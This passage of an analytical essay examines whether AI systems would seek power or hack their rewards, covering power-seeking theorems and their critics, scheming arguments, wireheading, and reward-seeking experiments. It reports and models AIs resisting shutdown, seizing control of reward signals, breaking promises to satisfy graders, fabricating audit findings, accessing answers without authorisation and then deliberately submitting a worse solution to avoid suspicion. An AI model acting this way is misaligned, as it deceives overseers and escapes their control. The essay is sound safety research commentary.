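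A defensible version of the argument applies to an AI that chooses fairly consistently, keeps its goals over time, and has goals that more resources would always help it achieve. The AI must also have no value strong enough to rule out seizing power, and it must expect to gain more by taking resources than by trading for them. An AI that met all these conditions would be dangerous whether it cared about chess, paperclips or pi. This claim is much narrower than Omohundro's "any design", but it gives developers several separate ways to intervene, since an AI that fails even one condition may have no reason to seize power.

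## Theorems that most goals favour power

In Gallow's five-prize example, an agent with random desires usually passes up the first prize because its favourite probably comes later. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems that apply a similar idea to many kinds of environment. They concluded that most goals make it best to keep options open and avoid being shut down. How much this shows about real AIs depends mainly on what "most" means.

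### Power as average achievable value

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, simple models of an agent that acts step by step. Each model has a finite number of states, such as "in the left-hand room" or "shut down". In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to the next state either with certainty or with a known probability. A reward function gives every state a number, and at each step the agent receives its current state's number. The reward function here serves as a utility function, representing what the agent wants, and not just as a training signal.

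Later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are together worth

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To find the power of a state s, they take a range of reward functions, work out the highest total V*(s) that the agent could collect from s under each one, and average the results:

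POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition of power subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front turns a total into an amount per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that offers a choice of two places to stay for ever has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three places, the power is 3/4.

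This definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. By the same standard, a person choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one available policy is to pick the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest an alternative definition that counts only what the agent knows how to do.

Power also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only reward function in the range gave 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state would have the most power. So Turner and colleagues needed a way to say that one state has more power than another for most goals, without relying on one particular range.

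### Counting by swapping rewards

They solved this by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. Suppose a patient agent, which cares only about where it ends up, comes to a fork. The left path leads to one resting place, L, and the right path leads to a choice of two, A and B. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. L gets the 3 in two of these, and A or B gets it in the other four, so going right is best under most of the assignments.

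The general proof pairs each reward assignment that favours left with one that favours right. Whenever L has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of L and A makes going right best instead. The assignments in which B is best also favour right, but are not paired with any that favour left. The same reasoning works in much larger environments, as long as the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

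The notation X ≥ₘₒₛₜ Y means that, for any starting rewards, at least as many reassignments of those rewards make X greater than Y as make X less than Y. The definition also applies to reassignments of a probability distribution over reward functions. There are two main results.

**More options give more power.** If the options at state s include a copy of the options at state s′, then

POWER(s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′)

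**Larger sets of options are more often best.** Let P(D) be the probability that a perfectly patient agent does best by ending up somewhere in the set D. If D contains a copy of another set D′, and the agent's other possible destinations share no states with either, then

P(D) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(D′)

A destination can be a single state or a cycle that the agent repeats for ever. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for less patient agents, but it requires the options to match step by step, a condition few environments meet. The sign ≥ₘₒₛₜ allows a tie, but the inequality is strict if the larger set contains a destination that has no counterpart in the smaller one and is the best choice for some reward function.

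Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, so a patient agent with at least two other places to stay will usually do better by avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost goes to a "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other destinations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, although most have nothing to do with the game's score.

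Seeking power in this sense isn't always best, so the result isn't a tautology, though it might sound like one. In another of their examples, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the route to the more powerful state is best only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for agents that see the whole state of a finite world and act optimally, while real agents usually see only part of the world and rarely find the best policy. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

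### Dreamland

The share of goals for which shutdown is best depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose a patient agent can end up shut down or in any of three rooms, and each of these four outcomes gets a different one of the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in six of them. If all 24 are weighted equally, shutdown is best in a quarter of them.

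If we replace the shutdown state with ten sleeping states, in which the agent only counts sheep, with a different flock in each, there are 13 resting places. Each has the highest reward in the same share of cases, so the highest reward is in the harmless region in 10 of 13 cases, or 77%. The three rooms and the agent's capabilities have not changed.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad calls such a region Dreamland. An agent there can move between any two states but can never leave. He uses it to challenge what he calls threat durability, the assumption that the danger would survive an easy technical fix. If the theorems predict behaviour, developers could make most AIs harmless by giving them a large enough Dreamland. But if a clever AI would realise that all the dreams are much the same, the number of states isn't a good guide to behaviour, and the original argument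 about shutdown fails too.

One reply is to count two states separately only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. The ten dreams would then count as one, and the share would return to 1 in 4. This is sensible, but the same rule has to apply outside Dreamland. An AI that wants only to fetch a quart of milk may have no preference among the millions of states the world could be in afterwards, so those would count as one too. The count would then depend on what the AI cares about, and the theorems were supposed to work without our knowing that.

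A better reply is that Dreamland would be a poor safety measure, because companies want AIs that work. If an AI went straight to sleep, its developers would change its training until it preferred working to dreaming. The resulting AI might well also prefer working to being shut down. But this reply relies on what developers select for, not on the number of possible goals.

### Shutdown, disempowerment and swapped values

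Thorstad also objects to what he calls premise shifting. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, but the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. He regards resistance to shutdown as a later step in the argument, because it explains why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, not why the AI would try. Disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, since it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

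Turner and colleagues concede that they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a case where it doesn't. Some friends ordering pizza are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend then has complete power over the order, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. But if the friends wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one could get their way only if the others couldn't stop them. Conflict of this kind links an AI's power to people's loss of it, but it arises only where the AI wants something that people would try to prevent.

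Thorstad's remaining objection, which he calls motivational inertness, is that swapping an agent's values shows little about what the agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the share of swaps that favour a crime would rise from one in two to three in four, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime.

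Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some reassignments may be much more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his critique, Thorstad (2024) replies that they need to argue for this difficulty. Without such an argument, he says, the theorems show at most that designers need to use some judgement.

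The theorems are still useful against the view that an AI will accept shutdown unless a programmer deliberately gives it a survival instinct. In the example with four resting places, an AI needs no such instinct to avoid shutdown, only a goal that ranks one of the rooms above shutdown. But someone might instead expect the AI to accept shutdown because they trust the designers' judgement, and counting goals doesn't address that reason.

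### From optimal policies to trained agents

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that agents act optimally. They studied decision-makers that are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest number is retargetable, because swapping the numbers changes its choice, and so is an agent that picks the lowest. If the possible outcomes are shutdown and three rooms, both agents avoid shutdown for three-quarters of the possible settings. A vacuum cleaner that moves right whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't cover it.

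This covers a much wider range of agents, and Turner and Tadepalli also used it to reason about an agent that learns to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the perverse agent avoids shutdown as often as the clever one, so the tendency comes from the number of outcomes and not from intelligence. The claim is also still about most settings, whereas a developer chooses settings for a purpose.

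In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theory to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Training determines how the agent values situations it has met but can leave open how it values new ones. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

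If training never involved any of the four resting places, it is consistent with every way of assigning rewards to them, and shutdown is again best in only 1 of 4 cases. If training included shutdown and gave it the highest possible reward, no consistent goal would rank a room above it. Real training lies between these extremes. Considering only goals consistent with training answers part of Thorstad's objection about swapped values, because the swaps now involve only what training left open. It still assumes that training doesn't favour some of the remaining goals over others. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad also points out that both extensions, like the original theorems, are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about gaining power over people.

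Turner later criticised how people used this work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", and he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them. He blamed this misdirected effort on the common assumption that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it, produces an AI that tries to maximise reward. He argued that in current methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that nobody has shown that the resulting AI seeks reward.

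Here Turner retracts the application of the theorems but not the mathematics. In an earlier online debate, he had defended optimal agents as a simplification worth studying first. His critic replied that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computing power, so it was a poor model of intelligence. Turner later agreed that studying optimal policies had been a mistake. He still thought the theorems might say something interesting about goals that an AI represents internally and uses to make plans. He also remained worried that people would deliberately turn AIs into agents and give them large projects.

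### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney wanted a result that didn't depend on rewards at each step. His agents move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and care only about the final outcome. He assumes that they maximise expected utility, and doesn't think money-pump arguments establish this.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random under three conditions. The draw must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is. It must be regular, giving every range of utility functions some chance of being drawn. And there must be no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, because such an agent would have no goals.

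He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence for an agent choosing between two paths, one of which gives it more power. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful path as the other, strict if it is more likely to choose it, and absolute if it is practically certain to. The result depends on what "more power" means. In the table, a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes, and an agent can obtain different lotteries by making different choices.

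| How path A gives more power than path B | Convergence on A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Strict |
| A lets the agent shift any lottery on B slightly in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more, once one swaps some outcomes | Weak |
| A lets the agent shift any lottery on B slightly in every direction, once one swaps some outcomes | Strict |

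Extra money or computing power might give an agent the ability to shift any lottery, if having more of these raised its chance of success at whatever it tried. Such an agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get this ability.

Swapping outcomes weakens the results because path A may offer more options without offering what the agent wants. Suppose path B gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Path A offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping X and Y turns B's lottery into the first of A's. But an agent will choose B if it prefers X to Y and A if it prefers Y to X, so the odds are even despite A's extra lottery.

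The results that don't involve swapping are the most secure, because they don't need the symmetry condition. If path A offers everything that B does, no expected utility maximiser can do worse on A, whatever its goal. This holds even if we divide sleep into ten kinds. Tarsney uses this result to argue that agents have a reason to survive, since an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

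He admits that this is an idealisation, and it can fail for an agent that cares about obedience. If its operators order it to shut down, the agent can't disobey and still get the outcome in which it obeyed. More generally, most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so one option rarely includes everything that another offers.

### Why power can't rank every option

One might hope for a better definition that gives every option a power score, so that agents with random goals would always tend to prefer the higher score. Tarsney proved that no such ranking exists under his conditions. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two options:

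- **Rule one out:** the agent eliminates any one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost one:** the agent gives any one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please likes three of the outcomes and dislikes one. An agent that is hard to please likes only one. If each agent assigns a utility of 1 to the outcomes it likes and 0 to the others, the expected utilities are:

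| Agent | Rule one out | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent chosen at random will probably prefer to rule an outcome out if nearly all agents are easy to please, and to boost one if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can meet Tarsney's conditions, so neither option can count as more powerful for random agents in general. Predicting the choice requires information about the agents' goals.

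The problem shrinks when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing is better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the theory predicts more about an AI with a good chance of dominating the world than about one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options.

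Even then, the agent's goals affect how much it will risk. Suppose either of the two agents above can bid for absolute power, and will get a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The hard-to-please agent can get 1/2 without bidding, so it will bid if its chance of success is above 50%. The easy-to-please agent can already get 1, so it has no reason to risk a bid. An AI with modest goals might therefore leave people in charge even if it could probably defeat them.

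Tarsney also considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. He suspects that the weak and strict results would still hold, because someone completely ignorant of an agent's goals has no reason to think this dislike more likely than a liking for power. But developers aren't completely ignorant of an AI's goals, since they can train it to avoid seeking power. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals.

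### Choosing a measure over goals

All these results, except those that hold for every goal, need a measure over goals, which is a rule for how much weight each possible goal gets. Not knowing which goal an AI will have does not determine those weights. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Suppose someone draws a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge. The puzzle is to find the chance that the line is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle.

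Choosing an AI's goal "at random" is ambiguous in the same way as drawing a line across a circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how one picks the line. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random on the edge, 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle, and 1/2 if one picks a random radius and then a random point on it for the line to cross at right angles. Each method treats a different set of possibilities evenly.

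A commenter on the post replied that human-friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure, unless someone built in specific information to favour them. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Like Gyges, the author pointed to evolution, which is not a random draw from the possibilities. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of possible animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would have legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

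Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a similar attack in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They criticise the argument that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. On this view, schemers are the likely result because there are more possible schemers than honest AIs, since a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while an honest AI needs a fairly specific one.

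Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer all the other problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these ways get nearly every problem wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should have memorised its examples and failed at everything else. Instead, it learned to solve problems it had not seen. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that do well in training but no better than chance on new examples, but ordinary training doesn't produce such networks.

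The parody shows that "there are more of these" doesn't by itself imply "training will probably produce one". Some readers object that the parody counts the wrong thing. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and far more parameter settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. Counting settings would therefore correctly predict that the network learns to add. A commenter on Turner's essay likewise says that the researchers he and others criticise had not meant to count rules for behaviour. But Turner answers that nobody understands the settings of large networks well enough to say what share of them would scheme, and at least one leading defender of the argument agrees. A better count may be possible in principle, but nobody has done one.

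Another reply is based on a real difference between the two cases. Developers notice when a network has only memorised its examples, because it gives wrong answers to new ones. A capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal, because failing a test might lead its developers to change it. Good performance on new problems is therefore weak evidence against scheming. This reply applies only to an AI that already understands its situation and can plan a long deception, and it doesn't show that training is likely to give such an AI a bad goal.

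Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with anything. They think it learns many habits suited to different situations, which people may describe as a goal. If so, a random draw from a list of goals is a poor model of training. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections don't justify nearly that much confidence, since refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming won't happen.

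One commenter in the debate cited a small experiment in which training corrected an unwanted goal. An AI learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. After the coin was moved in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to look for it, although countless strange rules would have fitted the new levels equally well.

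The theorems therefore need a further premise, that the process that gives an AI its goal is about as likely to favour one outcome as another. This was true of Gallow's random draw, and it might be roughly true in situations that training didn't cover. Training is meant to make it false everywhere else, and how far it succeeds depends on the training method.

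## The claim that a superintelligence would hack its own reward and stop

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed the lever again and again. The term wireheading, for an AI seizing its own reward signal, comes from experiments like this one.

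Stanisław Lem imagined something similar in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in a passage that *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* quotes. A dull machine does what people tell it, but a smart one "will first consider which is more worth its while", the task or a way out of it. The best-known modern version is Bach's joke that a superintelligence won't bother with anything harder than hacking its reward. He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Other people have made this comforting argument seriously.

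Nobody has proved this "theorem", and it is as broad a universal claim as Omohundro's about drives. Bach's sentence also says only that the AI will skip hard tasks. The conclusion that it would leave people alone needs five premises:

1. The AI's final goal is a high reading on its reward signal.
2. It can get control of the signal.
3. Getting control is easier than doing the task.
4. Once the reading is at its maximum, the AI wants nothing more.
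5. It ignores anything that might lower the reading later.

Lem's own machines don't fit the last of these. His "mimicretin" is a computer that plays stupid so that people will leave it in peace for good, which requires some thought about the future.

### Four agents and a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They gave four ideal agents, all variants of AIXI with unlimited computing power, access to a "delusion box". The box runs a program, written by the agent, that can change any observation before it reaches the agent.

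| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The total of its reward readings, each between 0 and 1 | Sets every reading to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Its chance of soon making the observations that count as success | Feeds itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
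| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

The agents have to discover the box. Ring and Orseau show that the reward-seeker will start using it no later than when its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward per step it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 67%. If r is 0.9, the agent has more to lose by being wrong, and the threshold rises to 91%.

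The knowledge-seeker is a counterexample to the claim that every superintelligence would hack its own inputs. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the most suitable kind of general AI, but they considered only self-deception. An agent that valued nothing except knowledge might learn a great deal from experiments on unwilling people.

The utility of all three agents that use the box depends entirely on what reaches their sensors. This is true even of the goal-seeker, because Ring and Orseau define its goal by its observations. An AI could instead have a goal about the outside world.

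### Goals about the world

Bill Hibbard proposed such a design in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The AI learns a model of its environment and calculates its utility from the model, not directly from its observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard compares this to how he cares for his dogs. He wants them to be well, and he judges how they are from his mental picture of them. A delusion would stop him from keeping that picture accurate, so he has a reason to avoid it. Hibbard claims only that the design should work in the physical world, not in every conceivable environment. It also needs a reasonably accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent without one has simpler problems, like a person who might shoot himself while drying his hair because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

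Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference into two formulas. Let s be a state the world might be in after action a, and r the reading on the reward sensor. A reward agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

and a utility agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

where u(s) is the utility of the state itself. The reading r doesn't appear in the second formula. Suppose a chess-playing AI scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and has a 60% chance of winning if it plays on. It could also reprogram its sensor to report 1 for ever, but would lose the game while doing so. Both agents value playing on at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The reward agent values reprogramming at 1 and does it, while the utility agent values it at −1 and doesn't. For the same reason, a utility agent would usually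 refuse to rewrite its own utility function, like Gandhi with the pill.

Defenders of the Lebowski theorem can reply that if engineers define winning by a counter, the machine has no obvious reason to care about anything beyond the counter. And if engineers can make it care about real chess games, perhaps they can make it care about people too, in which case there was nothing to worry about. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks it is easy to make a machine care about chess and hopeless to make it care about people. But a goal about something outside itself is enough to leave an AI with no interest in hacking its reward, even if it's the wrong goal. For example, a garbled idea of chess might lead it to fill warehouses with boards in winning positions.

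Everitt and Hutter also show that the problem can come back when an agent has to learn its utility function from rewards. Suppose the chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. It could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. The agent would then take the report as proof that losing is good, so it values the whole plan at 1 and prefers it to a neutral result. Their remedy forbids actions that would predictably shift the agent's beliefs about its goal. Under this rule it values losing at

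2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

and chooses the neutral result. In a small simulation with 20 states, a reward agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the highest reading. For the agent with the rule, under most settings, only states with a working sensor were allowed. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and gets one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. They add that some utility functions favour self-delusion directly, so having a utility function doesn't protect an agent unless the function is about the right part of the world.

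### Reaching the signal

Even if an AI wants a high reading, hacking the signal may be difficult or may harm other people. If the reward comes from a counter in the AI's own memory, changing it might take a moment and hurt nobody, but if it comes from computers in a guarded building, getting control of them might involve fraud, bribery or a break-in. The Lebowski theorem rules out only tasks that are harder than the hack, so each added protection on the signal leaves more tasks worth doing and makes the hack more drastic.

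This has led to a worry that research on securing reward signals could remove a natural safeguard. But developers will secure them anyway, just as they would retrain an AI that went to sleep in Dreamland. Even if the first ten superintelligences all hacked their rewards and harmed nobody, the developers of the eleventh might have found a way to prevent the hacking.

The word "easier" also suggests that the AI dislikes effort, as people do, but a reward maximiser doesn't unless its designers build that in. It chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward, even if that plan takes more work.

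### Why it might not stop

That comparison undermines the last two premises. Ring and Orseau's first agents are immortal, so they lose nothing by using the box. In a second version, the environment can rewrite an agent's program. In one special case of this version, the reward-seeker can turn into only one other thing, a simpleton whose readings are always 0. The reward-seeker can give itself a reading of 1 at every step as long as its program survives, and it gets nothing once its program changes. Its best plan is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

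The box doesn't blind this agent either, because the agent can fake only the part of its observations that carries the reward. It still sees everything else, so unlike a human drug user it can still reason about the world as well as before. The goal-seeker does have to blind itself, and Ring and Orseau expect that it might first seek a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

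We can put numbers on how much the future matters to the AI. Suppose an AI has just fixed its reward reading at the maximum of 1, and takes one reading a day. If it does nothing more, its owners have a 1% chance each day of noticing and switching it off. It could instead try to seize its power supply and keep people away from it. Half the time this fails, and the owners switch the AI off after one reading. If it succeeds, the daily risk falls to 0.01%.

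| What the AI counts | Hack and rest | Hack and seize control |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first reading | 1 | 1 |
| All readings, each worth 10% less than the one before | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| All readings over the next 10,000 days, equally | 100 | 3,161 |

An AI that cares only about the next reading has no reason to fight, and an impatient AI has a reason to avoid fighting. An AI that gives equal weight to the next 27 years should fight, even if its chance of success is only 2%. The result also depends on whether the owners would leave the AI alone, since resting would then already be safe. They probably wouldn't, because the AI uses electricity and does no work.

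The AI would judge any change to its own predictions by the predictions it has now. Making itself certain that nobody will ever switch it off would therefore seem useless to it, because a false belief does nothing to keep the power on. A reward reading with no upper limit would not make the AI stop either, because it would then want more memory to store a bigger number. Even an AI that did stop could leave something dangerous behind if it had first built a second machine to guard its reward signal.

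Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a more general argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward. The AI can't tell from its experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. It can easily find out by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. Once it learns that the reward depends on what the camera sees, it has a reason to keep the paper there permanently, which means removing people's ability to interfere, perhaps by force.

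Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that the AI forms hypotheses at least as well as people do and plans sensibly under uncertainty, including about when an experiment is worthwhile. They assume that it has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended, and that it gives up little by running the experiment. They also assume that the AI has enough possible actions for some plan of this kind to work, and that it can beat people in a contest that it is possible to win. The assumption about bias is the most doubtful, because training might well give an AI such a bias. The assumptions about planning also presuppose an AI that cares about reward over a long period.

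With its missing premises added, the Lebowski theorem covers an AI whose goal is a reading that has a maximum and who can reach the signal harmlessly. The AI must also either care very little about the future or face no threat to the signal. Such an AI is possible, and making AIs short-sighted could be a real safety measure. But training for the long tasks that companies want done selects against short-sightedness, so the theorem gives little reassurance about the systems people most want to build.

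### Does training produce AIs that want reward?

Both the Lebowski theorem and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's reply concern AIs that seek reward. Turner has doubted that training with rewards produces such AIs since his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because thinking about the button has never earned it any reward. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would change what the robot cares about.

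A toy model in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports part of this. Reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait tended to accompany good actions. Training made that trait more common, and made it less common when it accompanied bad actions instead. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it, however well it would have fitted the reward. Turner's robot is in the same position because it has never tried the button.

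Training can make an occasional trait common. Suppose a language model thinks about how its answer will be scored in 10% of its attempts. These attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0.5. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share would rise to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.45), or 15%, after one round and pass 50% after five. Real training is more complicated, but large language models are likely to think about scoring occasionally because their training data includes text about how developers train them.

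Variety in training may add to the pressure. A trick for one kind of coding problem helps only with that kind, but working out what the scorer rewards helps almost everywhere. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate after training, if the training is varied enough. Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a more general mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) and have checked it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

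This process could also favour goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do about equally well in training, and describes it as "far from certain" that any of them will arise. An AI might, for example, want whatever makes its developers keep using it. Simpler agents often pursue goals that nobody intended when they are placed in unfamiliar environments. Brown and Young (2026) studied this problem in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents from over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

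### Tests for reward-seeking

A model that aims to please its users and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the scoring is good. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. The researchers changed that belief by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.

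Each test used two copies of a model. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another, and the other copy read the reverse. If each copy wrote in the style it believed the grader liked, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents included both preferences because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that other people shared it, so a change of style didn't show whom they were trying to please.

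Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four kinds of task, perhaps because its training had been the least effective.

They then applied the method to four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, from a run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each snapshot and gave the copies 14 coding tests. On average, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the increase was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. The models' choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply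 become more responsive to authority in general.

The most worrying test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two cases.

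This is good evidence that training can make a model care about what its grader rewards. It doesn't establish that a high score was the model's final goal, because the measure also counts a model that pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. It also doesn't show that all training with rewards has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after such training, and the effect did not appear. We can't tell why from one failed replication, but Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect.

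Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, or get high scores in ways the designers did not intend, such as cheating on the tests that check a program. For one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Training models to reward-hack seems to make them more responsive to graders' preferences generally, though by very different amounts.

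None of these models hacked its reward and then stopped. A language model in ordinary use has no reward counter to set, and during training it earns the next reward by completing the next task, or appearing to. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to look for bad behaviour in other models. Under their first two scoring schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. It was still doing as much work as an honest auditor, but its reports were wrong. They mostly fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including harmless models, so that false alarms would lower the auditor's score.

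Some models also consider who might catch them. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported, in which its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". One case is little evidence of how often this happens. But the model could already get a perfect score, and it still planned around what people might do next. The comforting version of the Lebowski theorem assumes that a much cleverer machine would not bother to do that.

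## Proofs that advanced AI cannot be verified, controlled or built

Several writers have used theorems from mathematics and computer science to argue that nobody can verify that an advanced AI is safe, control one, or build one by learning from data. The theorems are sound, but the arguments are usually weakest where they move from a theorem about all programs, all problems or all sets of data to a conclusion about the AI that people will build.

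### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

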